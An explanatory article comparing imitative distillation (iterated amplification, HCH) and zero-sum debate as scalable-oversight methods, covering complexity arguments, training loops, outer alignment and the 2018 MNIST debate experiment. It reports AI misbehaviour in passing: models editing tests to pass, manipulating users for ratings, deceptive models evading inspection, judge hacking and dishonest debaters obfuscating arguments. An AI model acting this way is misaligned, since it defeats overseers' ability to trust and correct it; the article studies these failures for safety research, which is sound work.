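# Imitative distillation and zero-sum debate as ways to train AI on amplified human judgment

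## Two ways to train on judgments a human could not make alone

Imitative distillation and debate are methods for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to answer, or even to check, alone. In imitative distillation, a model learns to copy the answers of a human assisted by earlier copies of that model. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods in 2018. Both belong to the field now called scalable oversight, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as designing training protocols that use the growing power of AI systems to help people supervise those systems.

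### Where ordinary training signals run out

Training a machine-learning model requires a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. In supervised learning, someone supplies questions with the right answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

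For many tasks, a person can supply examples, verdicts or both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by what a human can contribute. People can label images, so a model can learn by copying their labels. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip by operating a robot's unfamiliar controls, but anyone can see whether the robot landed one, so a model can learn from people's verdicts instead. Questions are harder still when a wrong answer looks fine because its flaw is too subtle for the person to notice. Someone could point out the flaw, but a supposed flaw may not be real, and showing that may take a further argument.

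Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call some of these tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Waiting several years to see whether the economy grew would give a model too little feedback to learn much. Developers tend to pick a proxy they can measure instead, such as user satisfaction, but a model trained hard on that may learn to make things look better than they are or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The problem also occurs in tasks that look easy to score. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the tests so that they always pass, and leave the problem unsolved.

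### One archive, two procedures

Suppose a buyer wants to cancel a deal, and one paragraph in the contract archive decides whether the buyer may. The archive has 10 volumes, each with 10 chapters of 10 sections of 10 paragraphs, for 10,000 paragraphs in total. A lawyer can read any single paragraph and tell what it permits, but reading them all at two minutes each would take her about eight working weeks, and a training run needs answers to thousands of such questions. She therefore can't supply the correct answers as examples, or reliably judge a model's answer of "no", because checking it means reading the whole archive.

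Suppose the lawyer now has a model M that can already answer questions about one volume. She asks it ten questions, one per volume, and answers "yes" if any of the replies is "yes". The lawyer together with her copies of M is the *assisted human*, written Amp(M). M could have learned to handle a volume by copying an assisted human who asked about ten chapters, and so on down to single paragraphs, which she can read alone. *Distillation* trains a single model to produce directly the answers that the slower team produced. Imitative distillation does this by supervised learning, then repeats the process with the improved model as the assistant. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the general scheme iterated amplification, and they anticipate cases much like the archive, in which the human looks only at small parts of a text too large to read.

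If every copy were perfect, the lawyer would be consulting copies of herself, each of whom could consult further copies. Researchers call this idealised tree *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". For the archive, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 members, and none of them handles more than ten short replies or one paragraph. The tree ends because each question covers a smaller piece of text than the question above it. If each human passed her question along unchanged, the chain would never end and nobody would do any work. HCH is the ideal that repeated imitation is meant to approach, and nobody proposes to build it literally.

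In a debate, by contrast, one debater, the *proposer*, answers that the buyer cannot cancel, which commits it to "no" for every volume. The other, the *critic*, picks volume 7. The proposer stands by its "no" for each chapter of volume 7, and the critic picks chapter 3, then section 9, then paragraph 4. The *judge*, who may be the lawyer or a model trained to predict her verdicts, reads only that paragraph. If the paragraph lets the buyer cancel, the critic wins. The text must be genuine because, as Irving and colleagues point out, debate is useless if the debaters can lie about the evidence they reveal.

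In this case the critic could have cited the paragraph at once. The debate has to narrow by stages when the answer depends on many paragraphs together, such as when the buyer asks how many clauses grant a right to cancel. The proposer then states a total and a subtotal for each volume, the critic names a subtotal that is wrong, and the dispute shrinks tenfold at each turn.

Debate is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. Training would use *self-play*, in which the model argues against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Training aims for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. A proposer who falsely answers "no" about the archive loses to any critic who knows where the paragraph is, so a proposer facing a strong critic does best to answer truthfully. Irving and colleagues compare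 debate to Go, where a novice cannot judge a champion's single move but can count the score once two champions have finished the game.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly how many bits of evidence and argument a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. If a circuit of *s* simple logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. We can apply this to the archive by treating each paragraph as one bit, set to 1 if it lets the buyer cancel. The proposer records, after each paragraph, whether any such clause has appeared so far, which takes 9,999 gates, and the critic points to the one step where the record goes wrong. The judge reads 14 bits to find that step and 3 more to check it, 17 in all, and skips nearly all of the long transcript. The theorem assumes that the debaters never miss an error.

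### A shared origin

The debate paper appeared in May 2018 and the amplification paper in October, with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as authors on both, but amplification was the earlier idea. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues write that "we found debate while trying to better understand amplification". In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving called debate a version of amplification. He said that both start from the question of what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, and both replace that person with a tree. The tree consists of questions and subquestions in amplification, and of arguments and counterarguments in debate.

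Imitative distillation works on one layer of the tree at a time, since the assisted human splits a question once and relies on the model for everything below. A debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom, and the debaters choose the path. Christiano and colleagues see the largest conceptual difference in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the original question answers them, while in debate the answers come from a debater who is already defending a position. The copy that the lawyer asks about volume 7 can report what the volume contains, but the proposer answers after telling the judge that the buyer cannot cancel.

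### Why both ideals reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to ask how far each method could go if it worked perfectly. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. They replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Problems that H can solve alone form the class P, which the paper likens to supervised learning. If H only has to check a solution that someone else found, the class is NP, which corresponds to reinforcement learning with a single agent. Adding a critic who may answer the proposed solution raises the class of problems by one level, and each further exchange raises it by another.

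With a polynomial number of exchanges, the method reaches *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains P and NP, and nearly all complexity theorists believe it is larger than both, though nobody has proved it. It includes the problem of playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The reason is that every problem in PSPACE can take the form

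∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, there is a choice x₀ such that, whatever x₁ is, there is a choice x₂, and so on, such that H accepts the result for question q. One way to test this statement is to play it as a game in which the proposer makes the "there is" choices and the critic makes the "whatever" choices. H looks at only one finished game, and with perfect play the proposer wins exactly when the statement is true.

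Recursion evaluates the same statement. Suppose each choice is a single bit. An assisted human asks one copy whether the rest of the statement holds with the first bit set to 0, and asks another copy the same question with the bit set to 1. The human then answers "yes" to a "there is" choice if at least one copy says "yes", and to a "whatever" choice only if both do. The tree of questions has one layer per bit. So PSPACE can be described equivalently as games of polynomial length or as recursion of polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues match debate to the first description and amplification to the second.

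Their example is counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. There are about 10³⁰ numbers in that range, and the judge has time to test only one. The proposer states how many primes are in the whole range and how many are in its lower half, which implies a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and the critic says which. They repeat this on the half the critic chose, and after 100 halvings a single number is left for the judge to test. A tree of assisted humans would get the same total through 100 layers, with each member asking for the counts of two halves and adding them.

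The match depends on the polynomial limits in both descriptions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave a separate proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) that imitating a polynomial-time assisted human reaches at least PSPACE. In his construction, each copy carries out one step of a computer's run and passes the new state to the next copy, so the chain can become exponentially deep. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, shows that HCH with no cap on its depth reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE. This works because copies refer to the steps of a long computation by number, and even the number 2¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred binary digits to write. The follow-up still lists plain debate at PSPACE. Other rule changes also extend what the methods can reach. HCH whose members can pass along pointers to texts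 too long to read reaches every problem that a computer can decide, and debate with cross-examination also goes beyond PSPACE. It is therefore fair to call the plain versions equivalent under matching limits, but that claim is too strong for every variant.

### What the equivalence leaves open

All of these results concern perfect recursion and perfect play. Irving and colleagues say their complexity arguments are only analogies, and note that the theory assumes debaters with unlimited computation and a judge who makes no mistakes. Imitation needs an equally generous assumption. HCH could play flawless chess by searching every line of play to the end, but no trained model could reproduce the answers of such a large tree unless some enormous shortcut exists.

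Readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued over whether this makes the results useless. One commenter reasoned that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, so no real machine will reach these ideals, and safety arguments about the ideals do not cover real machines. Another replied that everyone expects trained models to fall short of the optimum, and that it still helps to know what the optimum is. He also thought P was a poor model of what people can do, since they can solve small instances of problems thought to lie outside P but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, which is well inside it. The reply is a good defence of doing the mathematics, but it doesn't answer the objection about safety, because a model near the optimum may behave quite differently from a model at it.

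Debate has a known example of such a gap. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a dishonest debater in the recursive form of the game can split an easy problem into intractable subproblems. A critic with unlimited computation would still find the false one, but a real critic may be sure that something is wrong and be unable to locate it. The paper proposes a protocol to deal with this, although *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that the protocol's guarantees hold only on average and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier work used.

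So we can't tell from the PSPACE result which route is easier to train. By October 2025, experiments had not tested the two equally either. That month, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) described the results for debate as mixed and listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

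## The case for imitating an assisted human

There is little evidence from realistic tasks, so the case for imitative distillation rests mostly on how its training loop works and on what a perfectly trained model would do. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* describes this loop, in which people show how to break a task into simpler ones but don't supply labels or a reward function.

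### One pass through the loop

Christiano and colleagues train a model M with the help of a human as follows:

1. The training program draws a question Q from a large pool.
2. The human asks a subquestion that would help with Q, and the current M answers it.
3. The human reads the reply and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
4. The human combines the replies into an answer A.
5. M trains to give A when someone asks it Q directly, with no subquestions.
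6. The loop starts again with the improved M.

At first M answers at random, so its replies are useless. The human can still answer the easiest questions alone, and M learns to copy those answers. With M's help on those, the human can answer slightly harder questions, and M learns to copy those answers too. If training finished each size of question before starting the next, the contract archive would take five rounds: paragraphs, sections, chapters, volumes and then the whole archive. In practice, M trains on questions of every size at once, and the assisted human stays slightly more capable than M.

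This only works if the pool contains the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. If the program drew only questions about whole archives, M would never learn to read a paragraph, and the lawyer's subquestions would get nonsense answers. Christiano and colleagues leave the system's designer to choose a suitable pool. The training target also moves whenever M changes, so they used an average of M's recent versions as the assistant, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests.

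Each pass uses a single step of decomposition only to produce an answer for M to learn from, and once trained, M can reach that answer by any method, not just the human's. It might learn that cancellation clauses usually sit near payment terms and look there first. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than looking at the problem as a whole.

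The loop closely resembles the training of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by searching for good moves and then training a network to predict what the search would choose. But AlphaZero's goal is to win, and the rules of the game define a win. In amplification, only the way the human splits questions and combines replies defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit. The human might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Some questions in the tree require deciding how to weigh present costs against future ones, and which risks are acceptable. The hope is that M learns these value judgments while it learns to forecast costs.

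All of this assumes that a human with several copies of M can do better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement, such as ten copies together doing 10% better than one, gives M something to learn. The copies can work one after another, without the internal politics of a human organization. The 2018 experiments couldn't show whether people can split real problems this way, because a hand-written program played the human.

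### A learned stand-in for the human

A training run needs far more answers than a person could write, even with help. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, the *human predictor*, to do the human's part. The real human works through some questions, and the program records each subquestion she asks and each final answer she gives. The predictor learns to make the same decisions. It then works with M on many more questions, and M trains on the answers they produce together.

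The predictor should need much less data than M, because it only has to choose subquestions and combine replies. In the archive example, the lawyer follows the same routine at every level. But M's replies change as it improves, so the real human has to keep giving the predictor new examples of how she responds to them. M can even play the human itself. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) suggests letting it do so for a fixed share of the questions, or mainly when it is confident.

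The drawback is that M is now trained to match the predictor's estimate of the lawyer's answer. Suppose one clause grants a right to cancel and a later clause takes it away. The lawyer would notice, but a predictor that has only learned her usual routine would answer "yes", and M would learn that mistake. Training therefore aims at HCH, the tree of humans consulting humans, only if the predictor is also accurate.

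### The imitation loss

The imitation loss measures how far M's answers lie from the assisted human's. A standard way to write it is

L(M) = 𝔼 [ −log p(A | Q) ], where A is the answer of Amp(M₀) to Q.

Here M₀ is the copy of the model that served as the assistant, which training treats as fixed. The term p(A | Q) is the probability that M gives to the assisted human's answer, and 𝔼 is the average over questions in the pool. If the lawyer and her copies answer "no", the loss for that question is about 0.1 if M gave "no" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if M gave it a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts M to lower the average loss.

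The formula doesn't measure whether A is true, so if the lawyer misreads a paragraph, the loss penalises M for reading it correctly. It also doesn't measure whether anyone likes M's answer, which distinguishes imitation from *approval-based training*. There, M writes an answer, the assisted human rates it, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely.

Imitation and approval-based training can teach M different answers even when everyone is honest. Suppose a clause is ambiguous, and 70% of the time the assisted human reads it as allowing cancellation. The imitation loss is lowest when M answers "yes" with probability 0.7. Under approval-based training, if "yes" earns a slightly higher average rating, M does best to say "yes" every time. The bigger difference is that in imitation the assisted human writes the answer M learns to give, while in approval-based training M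 can try any text, and whatever gets a high rating becomes more likely.

### Why perfect imitation gives HCH's answers

Suppose M imitates the assisted human perfectly. On questions that the human answers alone, M gives her answers. When a question needs only those easy ones as subquestions, she gets the same replies from M as she would get from copies of herself. She therefore gives the answer that two layers of humans would give, and M learns it. The same reasoning applies to every higher layer. For the archive, M eventually gives the answer that the full tree of 11,111 lawyers would have given.

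Training stops changing M once it reaches a *fixed point*, where M answers exactly as Amp(M) does. This argument works only if the tree of questions ends. If the human passes every question along unchanged, M can answer "yes" to everything, or "no" to everything, and the loss will be zero because the assisted human repeats M's answer.

The human can ask M the same question they are trying to answer without causing a problem, as long as they add something themselves. In one of the 2018 tasks, the program that played the human had to find the first step on the shortest route through a network. It asked M the same question, compared the reply with a second suggestion (sometimes a random neighbouring point), and kept the better one. This allowed M's answers to improve even though the question never got smaller.

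Hubinger notes that reaching HCH itself would require unlimited training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Every real training run falls short of that and leaves some errors.

### Hubinger's argument for imitation

Hubinger divides the safety of a training method into two parts. *Outer alignment* is whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise the training objective. *Inner alignment* is whether training will produce such a model, rather than one that pursues something else and happens to score well. His argument for imitation is about outer alignment in the limiting case where a model scores perfectly on the objective. He calls an objective *outer aligned at optimum* if every such model is at least trying to do what we want. This standard allows for honest mistakes, which HCH would still make.

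Hubinger cares about an objective's optimum, even though no real model reaches it, because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a model is trained on such a measure, such as user satisfaction, better training pushes it closer to the point where the measure fails. If an objective is safe even at its optimum, things can still go wrong on the way there, but better training doesn't push the model towards a bad end point.

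Hubinger thinks there is a strong case that imitation passes this test, because we know its optimum is HCH. HCH consists entirely of humans answering questions, and developers can choose those humans and tell them what to do. He hopes that all the optimisation in the system therefore comes from people acting on purpose, rather than from *memetic selection*, where ideas spread through the tree because they are good at spreading.

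The optimum of approval-based training is harder to describe. It is a tree of humans with models between them, in which each model picks the answer that the humans and models below it would rate most highly. Suppose M answers a question about volume 7 by claiming that a later amendment removed the right to cancel. If the lawyer rating the answer finds the claim convincing but can't check it, even with help from her own copies of M, then M gets the same reward whether the amendment is real or invented. In imitation, M gains nothing by inventing an amendment, because the lawyer writes her answer without seeing M's own attempt at the question, and the loss depends only on how well M predicted her answer.

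*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to make the same distinction. In ordinary supervised learning, the system's answer has no effect on the label it has to match. In debate, the reward depends on the user's judgment, and the user judges after reading what the systems wrote. Hubinger makes a related objection to debate, arguing that nobody knows what perfect play before a human judge looks like, whereas we can at least reason about how a tree of people would behave.

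Approval-based training might gain the same protection if the human wrote her own answer before reading M's, then rated how close the two are. Hubinger doubts that this would be enough, because the human still reads M's answer before giving the rating, and a clever answer could change her mind about what counts as close.

Imitation also lets M influence the answer it is trained to match, though to a smaller extent. The lawyer doesn't see M's answer to her main question, but she reads its replies to her subquestions, and those replies affect what she writes. The loss doesn't reward M for this influence, since it treats the assistant as fixed. But a model that had learned to minimize its future losses could exploit it. Hubinger mentions that such a model might give simpler, less useful replies to make the human easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in a system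 that predicts share prices. If enough people trust its forecast that a share will soon be worthless, the company may go bankrupt and make the forecast come true. Hubinger's remedy is to check that the model is *myopic*, meaning that it picks each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores the answer's consequences.

The inventors of amplification never committed to pure imitation. Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning in their experiments, but they expected many important applications to learn a reward function from the assisted human instead and train M to maximise it. In the comments on William_S's *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), Christiano wrote that he usually mentions reinforcement learning as the intended way to distil. The safety case for using only imitation comes mainly from Hubinger.

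### Is the optimum the right thing to look at?

Some readers objected to the definition of "aligned at optimum". For any model that scores perfectly, there could be a second that gives the same answers but first breaks into the computer it runs on. A loss computed only from the answers would be the same for both, so these readers argued that no such loss could be aligned at optimum. Hubinger replied that a model's output should include every channel through which it can affect anything. This answers the objection to the definition, but the loss in a real training run is computed only from text.

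A model could also match the assisted human on every training question and then behave quite differently once people rely on it. This doesn't refute Hubinger's argument, because his definition requires perfect performance on everything the model actually encounters, including after training. The discussion of *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* makes this point and classifies such failures as inner alignment problems. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it means the argument about the optimum doesn't show that these failures won't happen.

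Hubinger therefore always pairs imitation with a check by an assisted human. In one version of his plan, a human assisted by M inspects M for signs of deception each time the model it is copying changes. In another, M trains on both the imitation loss and the assisted human's estimate of how likely M is to do something catastrophic. The inspector is always at least as strong as the system that M was copying. M may still become stronger than that system, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger accepts that a deceptive model might be able to hide even from an inspector stronger than itself.

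### What if the human runs a search?

A more serious objection is that imitation may not avoid approval-seeking at all. HCH contains only humans, but they can use their assistants however they like. William_S describes a procedure in which the system samples many possible answers, asks an assisted human how good each one is, keeps the one with the best rating and trains the model to produce it. He compares this with plain reinforcement learning on the same ratings. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both methods produce the answer that the assisted human rates highest.

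Two commenters disputed the comparison. Wei Dai asked why imitation would aim at the highest-rated answer. If the assisted human makes only a limited search, perhaps for safety, M should copy the result of that search. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, said that the procedure wasn't imitation, because replacing the assisted human's rating with any other reward gives an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. To imitate, Shah said, you would ask the assisted human the question many times and train M on the answers.

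William_S replied that he was thinking of a human who is free to do anything, including run that search. Shah is right about the algorithm, but the problem remains if the human runs the search herself. If the lawyer searches every possible reply for the one her copies find most convincing, a perfect imitator will give that reply, even if it cites invented amendments. The imitation loss protects her from text that M chose in order to persuade her, but not from persuasive text that she searched for herself.

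The obvious remedy is to tell the human not to do it. William_S thought this might be hard without making the system less capable, and would first require working out what a "safe limited search" is. In a later exchange with Hubinger, he pointed out that developers can also restrict approval-based training and debate. They could limit debaters to sentences from a library that people wrote in advance, or to direct quotations from a human-written text. They could also choose a sceptical judge who rejects anything she doesn't understand, and use a model of her that rejects arguments unlike those in its training data. If imitation needs restrictions to be safe, a fair comparison would restrict the other methods as well.

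William_S still thought imitation was more likely to be safe by default for problems that people can split into parts without searching for the best-rated answer. He would use it as far as possible and fall back on approval only where necessary. But he worried that many problems can't be solved without such a search. One example is finding better ways to split up questions than people would think of themselves.

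### Hubinger's replies

Hubinger answered that HCH is "just a bunch of humans". He thinks there is a strong case that the whole tree is aligned if you tell those humans not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs. The instruction may make HCH less capable, but he counts that as a problem of *competitiveness*, meaning whether a safe system can do what people want from advanced AI.

A critic replied that on those terms alignment is trivial. If every human in the tree were told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, the result would be perfectly safe but nearly useless. Calling HCH aligned therefore means little unless you also specify how capable it must be. Hubinger accepted the point and restated his view as a prediction that HCH built from actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be misaligned. This claim is more modest than his original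 one, and nobody has tested it. He writes in his overview that HCH could be too weak, for example, because hard problems may need flashes of insight that no tree of people splitting up questions can reproduce.

Some versions of amplification show each human only a very short piece of text for security, because a longer text might contain a misleading argument or a blackmail attempt that turns the reader against the system. Her replies could then corrupt the people above her in the tree. But people who see only a few words at a time can do little more than follow fixed rules, and a large tree of people following fixed rules is a computer program. It could run any search, including a dangerous one, without anyone in the tree understanding it. Hubinger doubts that such a restricted tree could do much, and generally expects that people will have to see more. Seeing more lets them use their own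 judgment, which his argument relies on, but it also exposes them to the attacks that the short messages were meant to prevent.

### Could HCH itself behave unpredictably?

One critic accepted that HCH is a bunch of humans but was not reassured, because human society is also a bunch of humans and, he wrote, it often does things he couldn't imagine any single intelligent person deciding to do. Christiano and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that copies of M are trained only to solve the problem they are given, so the conflicting interests that cause so much trouble in human organisations shouldn't arise.

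But a group can go wrong without any conflict of interest. Suppose each lawyer follows a sensible rule of answering "yes" if a paragraph might allow cancellation, so that nobody misses a real clause. If one paragraph in a thousand is doubtful in this way, an archive of 10,000 paragraphs contains about ten such paragraphs, and a single "yes" decides the final answer. The group would therefore answer "yes, the buyer may cancel" for almost every archive, including those with no such clause. None of the 11,111 lawyers would have chosen that policy, and none reads enough of the archive to notice it.

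Hubinger grants that the humans in the tree might carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, and thinks there are ways to deal with this. In this example, the lawyers could report how doubtful each "yes" was. But someone would have to anticipate the problem and instruct them to do this, because a perfect imitator would copy the tree's answer with or without that instruction.

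## The case for training debaters against each other

Hubinger prefers imitation partly because nobody knows how perfect debaters would behave before a human judge. Irving and colleagues hope that both would tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### The rules

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater trains to raise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

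In the contract debate, the critic's only job was to attack the proposer's answer. Here both debaters answer and may give the same answer, so the rules never force either of them to defend something false.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater can't think of anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop, because a judge who had forgotten about the passport would have felt sure of Bali after the first two statements. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer, Alaska.

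Debate here is a training method, and once training is over, the model can answer without an opponent or a judge. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* stresses this because many safety researchers think of debate as something that trained models do before they answer. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that a win in a single debate counts as evidence only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms. She expects the benefit to come from training on many debates, until the model gives correct answers because those are the ones that win.

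### Why honesty should win

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game they played informally, in which two people argue about a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit that, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has now told a second lie to protect the first, and the second is easier to check. Each player may reveal one pixel, which nobody can fake, and Alice reveals hers once the dispute is about a single pixel.

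The argument that training will therefore produce honest debaters has several premises:

| What has to be true | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|
| Defending a false answer takes further false statements, which are easier to check | The debater who lies |
| The opponent can find one of those statements and attack it | The opposing debater |
| Refuting one statement is enough to win | The judge |
| The judge recognises the truth once the dispute is small enough | The judge |
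| Training brings the debaters to an equilibrium | Both debaters |

The last step relies on the game being zero-sum. Suppose that on some question an honest debater would beat any liar 80% of the time, and that the debaters swap who goes first, so neither has a built-in advantage. Two copies of the same model then each win half their debates. If both copies lie, either could raise its share from 50% to 80% by switching to the truth, so lying is not an equilibrium, even when both tell the same lie. The honest debater only has to win more than half the time, but this has to hold for each question separately, because the same reasoning favours lying on any question where some lie would usually beat the truth.

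The rule that one refuted statement decides the debate is unusual. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Here the debaters follow only one line of argument through the whole tree, so if it exposes a flaw, the judge must reject every claim that depends on the flawed one. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak point was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. Conclusions that rest on many weak clues are even harder to handle, because no single clue is decisive. The debaters could state how confident they are in each clue, so that an opponent can only attack overconfidence, but people are often bad at judging such arguments.

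Barnes's team found problems with the premises about the debaters when it had people who knew physics argue in front of judges who didn't. When each side accuses the other of a mistake, the judge can't tell which accusation to follow up, though the debaters know which mistake is real. The team therefore let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose where the argument went next. Exposing a real mistake wins the points back, so the rule favors honest debaters over dishonest ones, who keep losing points and never find a mistake.

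Dishonest debaters also avoided refutation by changing what their words meant. In a question about melting ice, one debater used "the iceberg" for the ice alone in one place and for the ice plus a trapped air bubble in another. The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. This is possible with models, though not with people. The copy's answers can't depend on which meaning turns out to be convenient later.

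Some questions are too hard for either debater. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission, since otherwise the better bluffer would win. If the judge accepts these admissions too easily, debaters will plead ignorance about everything. Developers would notice that, but they might not notice a debater who claimed to know more than it did when its opponent couldn't prove otherwise.

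Later theory has strengthened the case that debate rewards honesty. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that runs within a fixed time limit and earns the larger expected reward whatever its opponent does. The honest debater therefore doesn't need the unlimited computation that the PSPACE result assumed. The paper proves that such a strategy exists, but training still has to find it.

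### What self-play adds

If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she can tell lies that he can't refute. Self-play avoids this mismatch by using the same network for both sides. Speaking order may still matter, so developers could make the debaters speak simultaneously, or run each debate twice with the order reversed. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations. That would make a deliberate lie easy to detect, though the debater who detected it would still have to convince the judge.

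Self-play also supplies opponents of suitable difficulty throughout training. At the start, both debaters argue more or less at random, so Alice only has to do slightly better than random to win. Bob then improves along with her, so nobody needs to design progressively harder exercises.

Debaters can also discover winning arguments that no person would have demonstrated, whereas an assisted human asks only the subquestions she can think of. Suppose there are 1,024 possible holiday destinations and the judge can compare any two. In debate, Alice names one and Bob names a better one if it exists, so two statements are enough. A tree of assisted humans in which each member compares two replies needs ten layers to find the best destination. Irving and colleagues expect debate to have this advantage whenever there are too many possible subquestions or the useful ones are too hard for a person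 to find.

They are encouraged by programs that learned Go, chess and the video game Dota 2 by self-play. In those games, however, the rules decide who won. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, notes that other recent self-play methods for language models also take their rewards from reference answers or the rules of a game. In debate, the reward depends only on the verdict of a judge who is weaker than the debaters. Success at Go is therefore evidence that self-play can produce strong debaters, but whether they are also truthful depends on the judge.

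### The 2018 image experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from only four or six of its lit pixels, chosen at random. Two players saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They argued by taking turns revealing lit pixels to the judge. Neither could fake a pixel, but the player arguing for the wrong digit could pick misleading ones.

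The game had two versions. In one, the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and in the other it didn't have to and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to commit to a digit, the judge only compared the two digits the players had named, which looks easier than choosing among ten. The liar could still pick its lie, so the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the liar as the winner if it won any of them. Commitment still helped the honest player a great deal, because a liar who had committed to a 6 couldn't switch to an 8 when the pixels began to look like an 8.

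Irving and colleagues' explanation is that an image probably contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to a lie. The liar does better on images where this isn't so. The players could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest player couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have had a stroke, and 8 was one of the easiest lies to tell. The liar won on about one image in nine. A debater that could choose its answer and predict this judge perfectly would do best to lie on exactly those images.

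The experiment tested whether honesty wins when both sides play well, but it didn't train the players. They chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and picks the move that does best. They ran 10,000 trials per move and could consult the judge at every step. They learned nothing from one image to the next, so they couldn't forget how to catch a lie or drift from honesty into lying. They also didn't choose their sides. The players had more information than the judge, which is a simpler case than the one debate is meant for, in which the debaters reason better than the judge.

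### Does training to convince teach deception?

Irving and colleagues are uneasy about training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible, because it sounds much like training it to deceive, but they think the obvious fixes make things worse. If developers rewarded both debaters whenever both were honest, they would need a test for honesty, which nobody has. The debaters could therefore agree on a consistent set of lies and both receive the reward. In a zero-sum game, each debater has a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues add that the danger of deception is not unique to debate, since ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whatever scores it.

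That is a good reason to keep the competition, but debaters still earn reward for anything that persuades the judge, true or false. A debater may learn *judge hacking*, winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, of the DeepMind team, report that an opponent reduces judge hacking, but they don't claim that it eliminates the problem. A debater also loses the freedom to agree with the other side when the rules assign it the role of critic. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, the critic could win only if the judge rejected the proposal, and it learned to make harsh, spurious attacks.

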